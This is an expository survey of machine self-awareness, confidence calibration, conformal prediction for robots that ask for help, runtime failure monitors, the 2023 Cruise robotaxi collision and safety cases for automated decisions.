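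Meta-self-awareness is a system's awareness of how well its other levels of self-awareness are working. It is broader than self-assessment, which is the ability to estimate how likely the system is to perform its present task correctly. The robotaxi might compare its predicted brake temperatures with the measured ones, find that its prediction method is inaccurate in cold weather, and switch to another. It might also stop predicting brake temperatures on flat roads to save computing power. Lewis and colleagues count that decision as a benefit, but it is also a hazard, because the car could misjudge the road ahead and stop predicting just before a hill.

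The psychology is a source of ideas for the levels but gives them little scientific support. Knowing one's goals, for example, has little in common with being the only person who can feel a particular pain, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations capture only the spirit of Neisser's definitions. The word "level" is also misleading. Esterle and Brown (2020) point out in *I Think Therefore You Are* that Neisser's forms of self-knowledge develop in parallel from infancy and do not build on one another. A machine might likewise know its goals in detail but have no memory of its past. Lewis and colleagues advise designers to include only the levels that bring an identifiable benefit.

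### Bellman's features and the question of degree

Bellman and colleagues start from the physical machine and list six features of a complete self-aware cyber-physical system. In an insulin pump, these features might look like this.

- Viewpoint: the pump takes account of where its information comes from. If the glucose sensor has come loose, its readings no longer describe the wearer.
- Resources: it balances conflicting objectives during operation, such as frequent readings and a long battery life.
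- Own state: it tracks how well its motor, sensor and other parts are working, and identifies faults.
- Environment: it learns how the wearer's body normally responds, and detects departures from that.
- Goals and history: it uses its goals to make decisions, and keeps a record of its own behaviour and the wearer's responses over time.
- Reporting: it can trace and explain its decisions, such as why it withheld a dose at 3 a.m.

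Bellman and colleagues say that self-awareness "is not a binary property". They expect that even future systems will usually have only some of the six features, depending on what the application needs and can support. Self-awareness uses computing power, memory and energy, and it makes verification more laborious. For example, a pump that checks its battery too often shortens the battery's life. They therefore want researchers to account for these demands when measuring the benefits of self-awareness.

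Self-awareness can reasonably be treated as a matter of degree, but the degrees do not form a single scale. One pump might identify faults but be unable to explain its decisions, while another might explain every decision but be unable to detect a failing motor. Both are partially self-aware, but that description leaves out the difference that matters most to the wearer. Levels of autonomy have the same weakness. An assessor would learn more from a list of each pump's features, with evidence of how well each feature works.

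### Four neighbouring ideas

A machine's situation awareness is its knowledge of what is happening around it. A car working out whether it can stop before a junction needs to know about both ice on the road, which is part of the situation, and worn tyres, which are part of the car. Lewis's public self-awareness overlaps with situation awareness, and helps make sense of the Stockholm workshop's notes, which listed a warning of ice under "self-awareness". The warning becomes relevant to self-awareness once the car uses it to revise its estimate of its own braking distance.

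Fault diagnosis means identifying what has gone wrong. It can be part of self-awareness, but it can also be done from outside the system. A mechanic with a laptop can diagnose a car, and the car may have no access to the result. Self-awareness also includes knowledge unrelated to faults. For example, a robot arm in perfect condition might keep an estimate of how much it can lift at full stretch and reject heavier loads.

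Self-recognition means identifying a body or an image as one's own. Lewis mentions Nico, a robot that learns about its own body in an attempt to mimic an infant. Self-recognition is largely separate from the other abilities. A warehouse robot with accurate estimates of its battery charge, load and brakes might still stop for its own reflection in a glass door because it classified the reflection as another robot. Conversely, a robot that recognised its reflection could be wrong about all three.

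Conscious experience is the sense of self-awareness furthest from what engineers mean. Lewis and colleagues begin with the psychologist Alain Morin's definition of human self-awareness, "the capacity to become the object of one's own attention". But when they call a system's self-awareness "private", they mean only that the information comes from inside the machine, not that the machine has experiences nobody else can observe, as people do. *Self-awareness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Esterle, Dutt and colleagues, 2023) says that engineers need not accept that machines have subjective experience or sentience. In its account, self-awareness depends on "reflective loops", through which information about a system feeds back into its behaviour and goals. Another part of the paper, which collects the work of several research groups, however, suggests that a framework for self-awareness could be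 a first step towards a fuller theory of machine consciousness. An assessor need not settle whether machines can be conscious, because the answer does not change how reliable a brake monitor is.

### A thermostat, a speedometer and a camera network

Some thermostats test themselves. Suppose one checks, each time it starts, whether the signal from its temperature sensor is within a plausible range, and if not, shows a red light and keeps the heater off. It obtains and uses information about its own state, which appears to be enough for stimulus awareness, the lowest of Lewis's levels. The Dagstuhl working group's definition excludes the thermostat because it learns no model and does hardly any reasoning. The thermostat has a small part of one of Bellman's six features.

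The argument for calling the thermostat self-aware is that it tests itself, but even an ordinary thermostat detects a stimulus, the room temperature, and responds to it. If that is enough, nearly every machine with a sensor is self-aware, and the lowest level of self-awareness is not a useful distinction. It seems better to say that the self-test gives the thermostat a trace of self-awareness and to state which faults the test can detect. The test would miss a sensor that reads three degrees too high, because its signal is still plausible.

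Whether a car that measures its speed is self-aware depends on how it uses the measurement. If the car only displays the speed, only the driver uses it. Cruise control uses the speed to adjust the engine, which again meets the lowest level of self-awareness. A more advanced car would compare the speed measured at its wheels with a speed from satellite positioning. If the two disagree on a dry, straight road, the car might infer that its tyres have worn down, since a smaller wheel turns more often over the same distance. The car has then learned about the accuracy of its own instrument, and can correct the speed reading and plan to brake earlier.

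Lewis and colleagues hold that a group can be self-aware even if none of its members has knowledge of the whole. They take the idea from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who proposed brains, immune systems and ant colonies as examples, and they apply it to networks of smart cameras. For example, forty cameras in a railway station might pass the task of following a person from one to the next. Each camera learns which neighbours usually see the person next. When one camera fails, its neighbours receive no replies, so they stop passing people to it and widen their own views. The network has compensated for its own fault, although no camera stores a plan of the station or a list of working cameras.

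The information about the failed camera is spread among its neighbours, and it changes what the network does. This fits Lewis's definition, but it fits the working group's definition only if the neighbours' records together count as a model of the network. Either way, the arrangement is hard to assess because an engineer cannot look up the network's information in one place. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, notes in an overview that nodes in such systems may hold conflicting or out-of-date information. For example, two cameras might each operate as though the other were covering a doorway. Bellman and colleagues also warn that a large group of systems can agree on something false if they all have the same limitations, as forty cameras of one model might in thick smoke.

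### Whether the word earns its place

Much of what is now called self-awareness predates the term. Esterle, Dutt and colleagues, who favour the term, point out that specialists in testing and fault tolerance have studied self-test, self-diagnosis and self-repair for several decades. IEEE notes that many self-aware architectures implement a feedback loop that control engineers already knew well. A sceptic could fully describe the pump's response to a blocked tube as feedback combined with diagnosis.

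Mental language also has a poor record in computing. Esterle and colleagues recall that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network, the perceptron, claimed in 1958 that such machines could be "conscious of their existence". More recently, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Esterle and colleagues conclude that researchers should define their terms more precisely, but a definition in a journal has little influence on a buyer who reads "self-aware" in an advertisement.

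Specialists also use the term "self-awareness" loosely. Esterle and Brown propose "networked self-awareness" for systems that can reason about how other systems affect them, including systems they cannot perceive directly. Esterle and Brown apply the term to the pooling of data from Tesla cars into a detailed map of busy areas. Such a map could help a car drive well, but it describes roads and traffic and need not contain anything about the car.

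The best argument for the word "self-awareness" is that it brings together techniques that specialists developed separately. In a 2011 survey, Lewis and his co-authors found that researchers in several branches of computing used the word inconsistently and took little notice of work in the other branches. Lewis nevertheless thinks they had all reached roughly the same hypothesis, that self-awareness helps a system manage trade-offs between its goals in complex and changing conditions. With a shared vocabulary, a robot designer can more easily find and reuse a method from cloud computing.

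A shared vocabulary can also help engineers see what a design lacks. Esterle and colleagues cite an analysis of several common AI designs, including feed-forward neural networks, which found that none could reflect on itself. An engineer who checks the robotaxi against the five levels might discover that it predicts its brake temperature but never compares the predictions with the actual temperature. The words "feedback" and "diagnosis" are less likely to prompt that check, because the brakes are working and the fault is in the car's knowledge of them.

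There is little evidence that the vocabulary leads to better systems. Lewis and colleagues used their framework to design software that selects cloud services as prices, workloads and goals change. In a structured review of scenarios, they compared the design with a well-known three-layer architecture and concluded that theirs coped better with change but might require more communication. The review was qualitative, they were judging their own design, and they did not compare it with MAPE-K, the model from which a self-aware design most needs to be distinguished.

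On balance, the term "self-aware" is more useful to designers, who can use the levels and features as a checklist, than to assessors. An assessor cannot test the claim that a pump is self-aware until somebody specifies what it detects, how accurately and how soon, for example that it detects a blocked tube within two hours.

### Whether autonomy requires self-awareness

NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) appears to make self-awareness a part of autonomy. It defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and sorts the necessary technology into four categories:

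- situation and self-awareness;
- reasoning and acting;
- collaboration and interaction;
- engineering and integrity.

NASA's category of situation and self-awareness covers the state of both the environment and the system. Examples include estimating a battery's health and noticing that a rover is sinking too far into loose sand. The rover example shows why NASA combines the two, since the sinking depends on the rover's weight and wheels as much as on the sand. The category includes anomaly detection, but NASA places fault diagnosis under reasoning and acting. For example, a rover uses awareness to notice an unusual current in a wheel motor and reasoning to infer that a bearing is worn. The boundary is loose, and NASA cross-references the two entries.

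The taxonomy does not show that every autonomous system must be self-aware. NASA designed it to describe and assess the technology that its autonomous systems need as a group, and a single system may not need all of it. For example, collaboration is one of the four categories, but a lone probe can be autonomous without collaborating. NASA's definition of a system can also include people, so a crewed spacecraft that loses contact with Earth may still operate independently of external control while an astronaut, rather than a computer, checks the oxygen.

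A machine can make its own choices with little information about itself. The chess robot that Sifakis describes selects its moves without estimating the wear in its arm, and if the arm fails, somebody repairs it. A machine needs self-awareness when it has to look after itself, which Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency. A rover that has to cross a crater without help must estimate whether its battery will last, and the longer it goes without maintenance, the less it can rely on figures that engineers stored before launch. Bellman and colleagues attribute the tight human control over Curiosity to the rover's severe shortcomings in understanding and assessing its situation, and they argue that better self-awareness would let NASA give a rover more autonomy.

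A system can also be self-aware without being autonomous, at least under the Dagstuhl working group's definition. A monitoring system on a ship's engine might learn how the engine normally vibrates, predict that a bearing will fail within a week, and report this to the crew, who make every decision. Bellman and colleagues would probably not count this as a full example of self-awareness, because they treat self-aware cyber-physical systems as a subclass of adaptive and autonomous ones. The accuracy of the prediction matters more to the crew than the classification. They may have stopped inspecting the engine themselves, so if the system misses a failing bearing, they may keep the engine running.

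## Self-assessment

A ship's crew that relies on a monitor to predict bearing failures needs to know how far to trust each prediction. The monitor might be accurate in calm water but poor in a storm, when the whole hull vibrates. A monitor with self-assessment would estimate, during operation, how likely each of its predictions is to be right. Bellman and colleagues list challenges for wearable medical devices such as insulin pumps, and consider the most important to be recognising when the device must request help.

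### Calibrated confidence

Many learned models attach a confidence to each answer. A model in an insulin pump might predict, with 95% confidence, that the wearer's glucose will stay at a safe level for the next hour. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 predictions made with 95% confidence come true. Engineers could check this by comparing, say, 1,000 of the pump's predictions with what happened.

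| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% |
| 95% | 500 | 410 | 82% |

The model is overconfident, and most of all when it is most confident. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success, weighted by the number of predictions, is

(200 × 1 + 300 × 8 + 500 × 13) ÷ 1,000 = 9.1 percentage points

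The bottom row matters most for safety. If the pump gives no alert when its confidence is at least 95%, 90 wrong predictions out of the 500 in that row go unflagged, when its designers would expect about 25.

Engineers can correct the figures, for example by making the pump report 82% whenever the model's raw output is 95%. But the correction's accuracy depends on the data behind it. If the model was right in 245 of 250 such predictions by day and 165 of 250 at night, the corrected figure would be too low by day and far too high at night, when the wearer is asleep.

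Calibrated confidence can also be useless. The pump's model was right 744 times out of 1,000. If it had reported 74.4% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated on these data, but the pump could not have used that figure to tell which predictions were more likely to be right.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Confidence is least reliable when an input resembles nothing in the training data. A classifier trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide its confidence among those three, so it may label a horse as a cyclist with 97% confidence. Engineers can add a separate detector that estimates how unusual the input is.

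One common method compares the lists of numbers that a neural network produces from images. Similar images usually produce similar lists, so the detector can measure how far a new image's list is from those of the nearest training images and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. If engineers set the threshold so that 99% of ordinary images fall below it, about 1% of ordinary images will cause false alarms in use, as long as they resemble the images used to set the threshold.

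Esterle and colleagues describe a related ability in a system that has several models of itself and its surroundings. The system works out which model best fits the current data and detects when none fits. A robotaxi might have one model of how it slows down on a dry road and another for a wet road. If neither model predicts the deceleration measured when the car brakes, the car can slow down further, even with no model of ice.

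A system may still classify an unfamiliar input correctly. A bus in new colours, for example, may set off the detector even though the classifier recognises it easily. Errors on inputs that look familiar are more dangerous. An image of a person in a dark coat at night can look much like the thousands of images of empty roads in the training data, so the classifier misses the person and the detector raises no alarm.

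### Monitoring a vehicle's abilities

Andreas Reschka, Marcus Nolte, Markus Maurer and colleagues, vehicle engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, divide a driving task into skills and draw these as a graph, in which each skill depends on others and ultimately on sensors and actuators. Following another car, for example, depends on estimating its distance and speed and on being able to brake. During operation, each skill becomes an "ability" with a current level of performance, which the vehicle works out from its measurements and from the abilities below it in the graph.

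Suppose heavy rain reduces the distance at which a car can detect a stationary vehicle to 60 metres. The car needs one second to react and can then slow down at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), it travels 20 metres while reacting and 40 while braking, for a total of 60. A car that tracks its detection distance can therefore limit its speed to 72 kilometres an hour, even though none of its parts has failed.

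Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, used a coarser scheme. A regulatory filing, Cruise (2024), includes a table of five "degraded states", each of which links a loss of ability to a response:

1. The vehicle needs maintenance but can finish its shift.
2. A safety system has a tolerable malfunction, so the vehicle completes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair.
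3. A malfunction puts the ability to drive at risk, so the vehicle pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road.
4. The vehicle has lost part of its main driving function, and slows gradually to a stop while steering clear of places such as junctions.
5. The vehicle has lost the main driving function completely, and stops quickly in its lane.

An assessor can check such a table line by line. But the table starts from malfunctions, so if every component works as built and the software misjudges the scene, there may be no trigger for the vehicle to leave normal operation.

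### A robot's model of its own body

A robot can detect damage by comparing its movements with the predictions of a self-model, which describes how its body should move in response to a command. Engineers can derive the model from drawings, or the robot can learn it by moving and recording the results.

For example, a robot's arm might have two segments, each half a metre long, stretched out straight. The robot commands its shoulder to turn upwards by 10 degrees, and its model predicts that the tip will rise by 17 centimetres, but its camera shows a rise of only 13. Half the outer segment may have broken off, or the shoulder motor may be weak and have turned only 7.5 degrees. Both faults would produce the same reading, so the robot next bends only its elbow by 10 degrees. This moves the tip by about 9 centimetres if the outer segment is complete and about 4 if it is broken. The robot can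 then tell which fault it has and correct its model.

With a corrected model, the robot can simulate an action before attempting it and reject a reach that is now too long. Esterle and colleagues consider such simulation valuable, but they say researchers still need methods for a machine to learn interpretable models of itself without supervision while it operates in a complex environment. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) concerns the next step, which is how a damaged robot's planner should account for risk.

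Continual learning can also hide damage. If a joint wears out slowly and the robot updates its self-model every day, its predictions will keep matching its movements and it will never detect the wear. Keeping a copy of the original model for comparison would avoid this.

### Robots that ask for help

An estimate of confidence only helps if the machine does something sensible with it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method that uses confidence to decide whether a robot should ask a person for help. It is for robots that plan their actions with a large language model. In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, and language models are prone to making wrong choices with high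 confidence.

KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence. Since these confidences may be badly calibrated, KnowNo applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique.

1. Engineers collect *N* scenarios that are typical of the robot's future work, and label the correct option in each.
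2. They give each scenario a calibration score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, is the quantile, *q*.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − *q*.
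5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, and the acceptable failure rate is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth score, 0.70, and the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. In the example with two bowls, the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.36 to the metal one, 0.11 to both together and very little to anything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option 0.90, the robot would have gone ahead.

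A stricter target makes the robot ask more often. With an acceptable failure rate of 10%, the position is 9, *q* rises to 0.90 and the threshold drops to 0.10. The robot now also has to ask whether the person wants both bowls in the microwave.

### The guarantee and its limits

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee:

probability that the remaining options include the correct one ≥ 1 − ε

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the correct option stays in the set. If the person then answers correctly, the robot has the right plan.

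KnowNo's guarantee does not depend on the language model being accurate, but a poor model makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues tried the method with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. It still reached its target of 85% correct plans, but it would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

The 80% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of nine could produce a much worse threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, which took up to four hours to label. They then tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the set they had collected.

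In a plan with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect what it meets later, so KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one scenario and scores it by the step at which the model had least confidence in the correct action. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The results below compare 50 trials of KnowNo with 50 of a simpler method, which adds up the model's raw confidences until they reach a set total. Ren and colleagues tuned the simpler method to produce plans as good as KnowNo's.

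| | KnowNo | Simpler method | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps at which the robot asked | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials in which it asked at least once | 92% | 100% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the method it was compared with, but it still needed help in 92% of trials, so the robot depended heavily on people. Because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, it might ask less often in ordinary use.

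The guarantee also covers only whether the plan is correct, and a robot with a correct plan can still fail, for example by dropping a bowl. When Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85%, it had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. They acknowledge that the guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the plan, and that people answer its questions faithfully.

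The most important assumption is that the calibration scenarios match the operating conditions. Suppose a robot handles 95% of clear requests correctly and 50% of vague ones. If nine in ten calibration requests are clear, its overall success rate is 90.5%. In a household where half the requests are vague, the same robot's rate falls to 72.5%, and it cannot detect this drop from the threshold alone. Even when the conditions match, the guarantee is an average, so the failures may be concentrated in one kind of task, such as handling knives.

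Later researchers kept the basic method and worked on its weaknesses. *CoFineLLM* (2025) scores each calibration mission by the planner's worst error at any step, much as KnowNo does, but also fine-tunes the language model. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate using camera images and verbal instructions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses the matching assumption directly, with a "robust" form of conformal prediction for planning in changed surroundings. A robust method must still assume a limit on how much the surroundings can change, because no calibration data can support a guarantee for all conditions.

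### Detecting failure as it happens

KnowNo assesses a plan before the robot acts. A runtime monitor can keep checking while the robot moves and raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Several recent monitors are for robots controlled by a single vision-language-action model.

*Progress Probes* (2026) defines such a monitor as a function that converts everything the robot has observed and done so far into one number, which measures how far the run departs from a successful one. The monitor raises an alarm when the number first exceeds a threshold. Two measures of quality follow from this. The false positive rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the mean detection time is the average time to an alarm in the failed runs that the monitor detects. A monitor that misses nine failures in ten but detects the tenth early would have a short mean detection time,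 so an assessor also needs to know the share of failures detected.

The harder question is whether a monitor works on tasks it was not trained on. *SAFE* (2025) tests this by training a monitor only on "seen" tasks and keeping every run of the "unseen" tasks for the final test. Robots attempted both kinds of task, in simulation and in the real world, and each run was labelled a success or a failure. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, and an alarm either stops the robot or brings in a person to take over.

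*FailureSpot* (2026) uses a similar design to find the moment at which a run starts to go wrong. For the main test, the researchers trained the monitor on 90 runs of three long manipulation tasks, then tested it on another 60 runs of those tasks and 350 runs of seven unseen ones. The alarm threshold varies during a run because even a successful robot may look less steady while grasping something. The threshold is based on successful runs of the three seen tasks, so the guarantee of conformal prediction does not automatically extend to the other seven, and performance on those has to be measured.

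*FailureSpot* reports balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on failing moments and its accuracy on sound ones. If 95% of moments are sound, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) covers six real-world tasks, including precise stacking and a long kitchen task, as well as a large simulated benchmark. STAC, one of the existing methods it uses for comparison, relies on these robots planning several movements at a time and then planning again before finishing them. If the new plan contradicts the old one where they overlap, the robot may be failing. STAC needs no examples of failure, but it would presumably miss a robot that reaches steadily for the wrong cup. The comparison methods were also too slow to run live with the study's settings, so the researchers applied them to recordings.

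The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does. Each detector did well on some of the real-world tasks, but only the combination did well on nearly all of them. The result supports using several kinds of evidence at once, although combining detectors this way also produces more false alarms. If each detector raised a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, independently of the other, the pair would do so in almost 10%.

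A monitor trained in one setting may fail in another for the same reasons as the robot it monitors. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether engineers can make monitors more robust by training and calibrating them on altered versions of familiar scenes, for example with the camera moved slightly or the lights dimmed. The approach seems promising for changes that engineers can anticipate, but less promising for changes they can't.

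### Rare conditions and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose an automated vehicle makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them in unfamiliar conditions. Its monitor detects 95% of the unfamiliar conditions and raises a false alarm in 1% of the familiar ones. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
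|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar conditions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. To make half of them true without missing more cases, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. But if one decision in ten occurred in unfamiliar conditions, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Engineers therefore can't tell much about a monitor's usefulness from its detection and false alarm rates until they estimate how common unfamiliar conditions are.

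The monitor is correct far more often when it raises no alarm than when it raises one. Without an alarm, the chance that conditions are unfamiliar is about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. But the five missed cases may be the worst ones, because nothing triggers the vehicle to take precautions.

Whether 999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. Slowing down slightly for a few seconds would do little harm. Stopping in a motorway lane 999 times would be more dangerous than having no monitor. If the alarms go to a human supervisor, eleven false ones for every true one will probably make the supervisor stop paying attention.

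*RESCUE* (2026) argues for judging a monitor together with the interventions it triggers. Its method restores a robot to an earlier point in a run, checks whether an intervention from there leads to recovery, and compares interventions by the resources needed to complete the task. A correct alarm is of little use if the robot has already dropped the glass it was holding, and an alarm can do harm if it interrupts a robot that would have recovered unaided.

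### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes at Cruise's request, and Cruise released a redacted version of Exponent's report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from that report and a law firm's account of Cruise's response. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

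A Nissan with a human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The times below are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest that they may collide, but its software does not consider this possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
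| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and enters a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. Koopman says it could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. Exponent calculated that the last chance to brake in time came 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the pedestrian landed, so the margin was extremely small.

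They agree about the second movement. Exponent's report accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on. The robotaxi also detected a collision, but its software wrongly inferred that the pedestrian had hit the side of the vehicle. The software located impacts using its record of where nearby objects had just been, and that record did not show the pedestrian's true position. The vehicle's body hid most of her from the relevant laser sensors, which could detect only her raised leg.

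The robotaxi's software selected its response for a side collision, which was to pull over into the outermost lane and reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. This response was milder than the one for a frontal collision, in which the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

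Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the robotaxi was not in a degraded state before the crash. A monitor that checked only for broken parts would have had nothing to report. The software got the pedestrian's location wrong. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough, according to Exponent, because the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response to a collision.

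The robotaxi lacked two kinds of self-knowledge. The first was knowledge of its physical situation, because it did not recognize that a person was under it. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The second was self-assessment. The robotaxi had been losing track of the pedestrian since shortly after the Nissan hit her, and its sensors had a poor view of the area around its bumper. Both were reasons to doubt the conclusion that the impact was on the side, but the vehicle acted on that conclusion a twentieth of a second after stopping.

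One form of self-monitoring did help. The pedestrian's body resisted the vehicle's motion, so the left rear wheel turned differently from the others. The software detected this mismatch without identifying its cause, put the robotaxi into a degraded state and made it stop. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that this degraded state calls for slowing gradually, and the vehicle took another three seconds to stop.

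Koopman recommends that a robotaxi wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the vehicle was already pulling over by then. The recommendation resembles KnowNo's rule, since the person who was hit could still have been either beside the car or under it, and a human helper could have determined which.

Conformal prediction would have been little use in setting the threshold. According to the law firm's account, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise robotaxi in more than five million miles, so engineers had no similar cases for calibration. They would not need such data for a fixed rule that, after hitting what may be a person, the vehicle must not move until somebody has checked. The rule would leave some robotaxis blocking the road after trivial bumps, but that is much less harmful than injuring a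 pedestrian further. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded Cruise vehicles may have encouraged the company to get them out of the way quickly.

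## Delegated decisions in a safety case

Most automation moves decisions from people to machines, although some rules return a decision to a person, such as one that keeps a robotaxi still after a collision until somebody has checked it. While a person drives, the manufacturer can rely on the driver to notice what the software misses, handle situations that no engineer described, and answer for the result. When the machine decides, engineers have to find other ways to detect and handle such problems, and responsibility becomes harder to assign.

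### Judgement that nobody wrote down

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes these losses as three gaps. The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and its written requirements. Hawkins and colleagues find this gap in learned components, but it also affects whole systems. The responsibility gap arises when people helped to cause an injury but had too little control or knowledge to deserve blame. The liability gap leaves an injured person to bear the loss because nobody has a legal duty to pay. The paper traces all three gaps to surroundings too complicated and changeable to specify, systems too complicated to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

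One example is an obstacle in a lane beside a solid centre line. Crossing the line may be illegal, but drivers do it when they can see that nothing is coming, and other drivers expect it. A car that stops and waits may be hit from behind. A driving instructor can rely on the pupil learning to judge how much clear road is enough, but the designer of an automated car has to define it, along with what counts as an obstacle and how long to wait before going round.

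With machine learning, a car could learn such things from examples, so developers would not have to specify the behaviour. Burton and colleagues argue that developers would instead have to show that the model learned what people intended. They imagine a model that assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next, which looks the same to a human, it assigns 26% to a person and 67% to a road sign.

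People can also delegate part of a decision. AI Clinician, another of their examples, recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis, and a doctor decides whether to follow the advice. The system uses 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states but does not account for how each patient reached their state. It may suggest more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Burton and colleagues doubt that the doctor is a dependable check. A doctor who works out the treatment independently gains little from the system, and a busy one may just accept its recommendation.

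Car developers narrow the semantic gap mainly by restricting what the car does. They keep it to mapped areas, forbid overtaking, limit learned software to functions that other components can check, or require a driver to supervise. Each restriction makes the car less useful, and relying on a driver also requires proof that the driver pays attention.

### Whether to enter a blocked junction

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a crossroads at a green light, and a delivery van has stopped in its lane just beyond the junction. If the robotaxi enters and the van doesn't move, the robotaxi will block cross traffic when the lights change. A competent driver sees the van, perhaps notices someone unloading parcels, and waits before the junction without much thought.

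The University of York's method for decisions like this is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). It covers the whole system, while AMLAS covers the learned components inside it. McDermid and colleagues outline SACE's eight phases in general terms. The phases might apply to the junction as follows.

Engineers first define the operating context by listing the decisions the robotaxi makes for itself and describing the conditions it will work in. York calls this description of the conditions the operational domain model. The safety case has to claim that the model includes everything in the surroundings that could affect safety, in enough detail. For example, a model that classifies vehicles only as moving or parked cannot represent a van that has stopped but will leave in thirty seconds.

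Next they look for hazardous scenarios. McDermid and colleagues think that in complex surroundings engineers can only realistically identify hazards one scenario at a time. For the junction, these might include:

- the robotaxi enters, the van does not move, and crossing traffic hits the robotaxi;
- the robotaxi waits at a green light, and an impatient driver swerves round it into the junction;
- the robotaxi crosses the centre line to pass the van and meets a motorcycle;
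- the robotaxi pulls up close behind the van just as someone steps out from beside it.

Waiting appears on the list too, so "stay out if unsure" is not automatically safe.

The safe operating concept then outlines how the robotaxi avoids these outcomes. A reasonable concept is that the robotaxi enters the junction only if it can also leave. McDermid and colleagues say the concept should require an automated vehicle to give way to emergency services, and they note that this has not always happened in practice. But if an ambulance is stuck behind the robotaxi, giving way might mean driving into the blocked junction.

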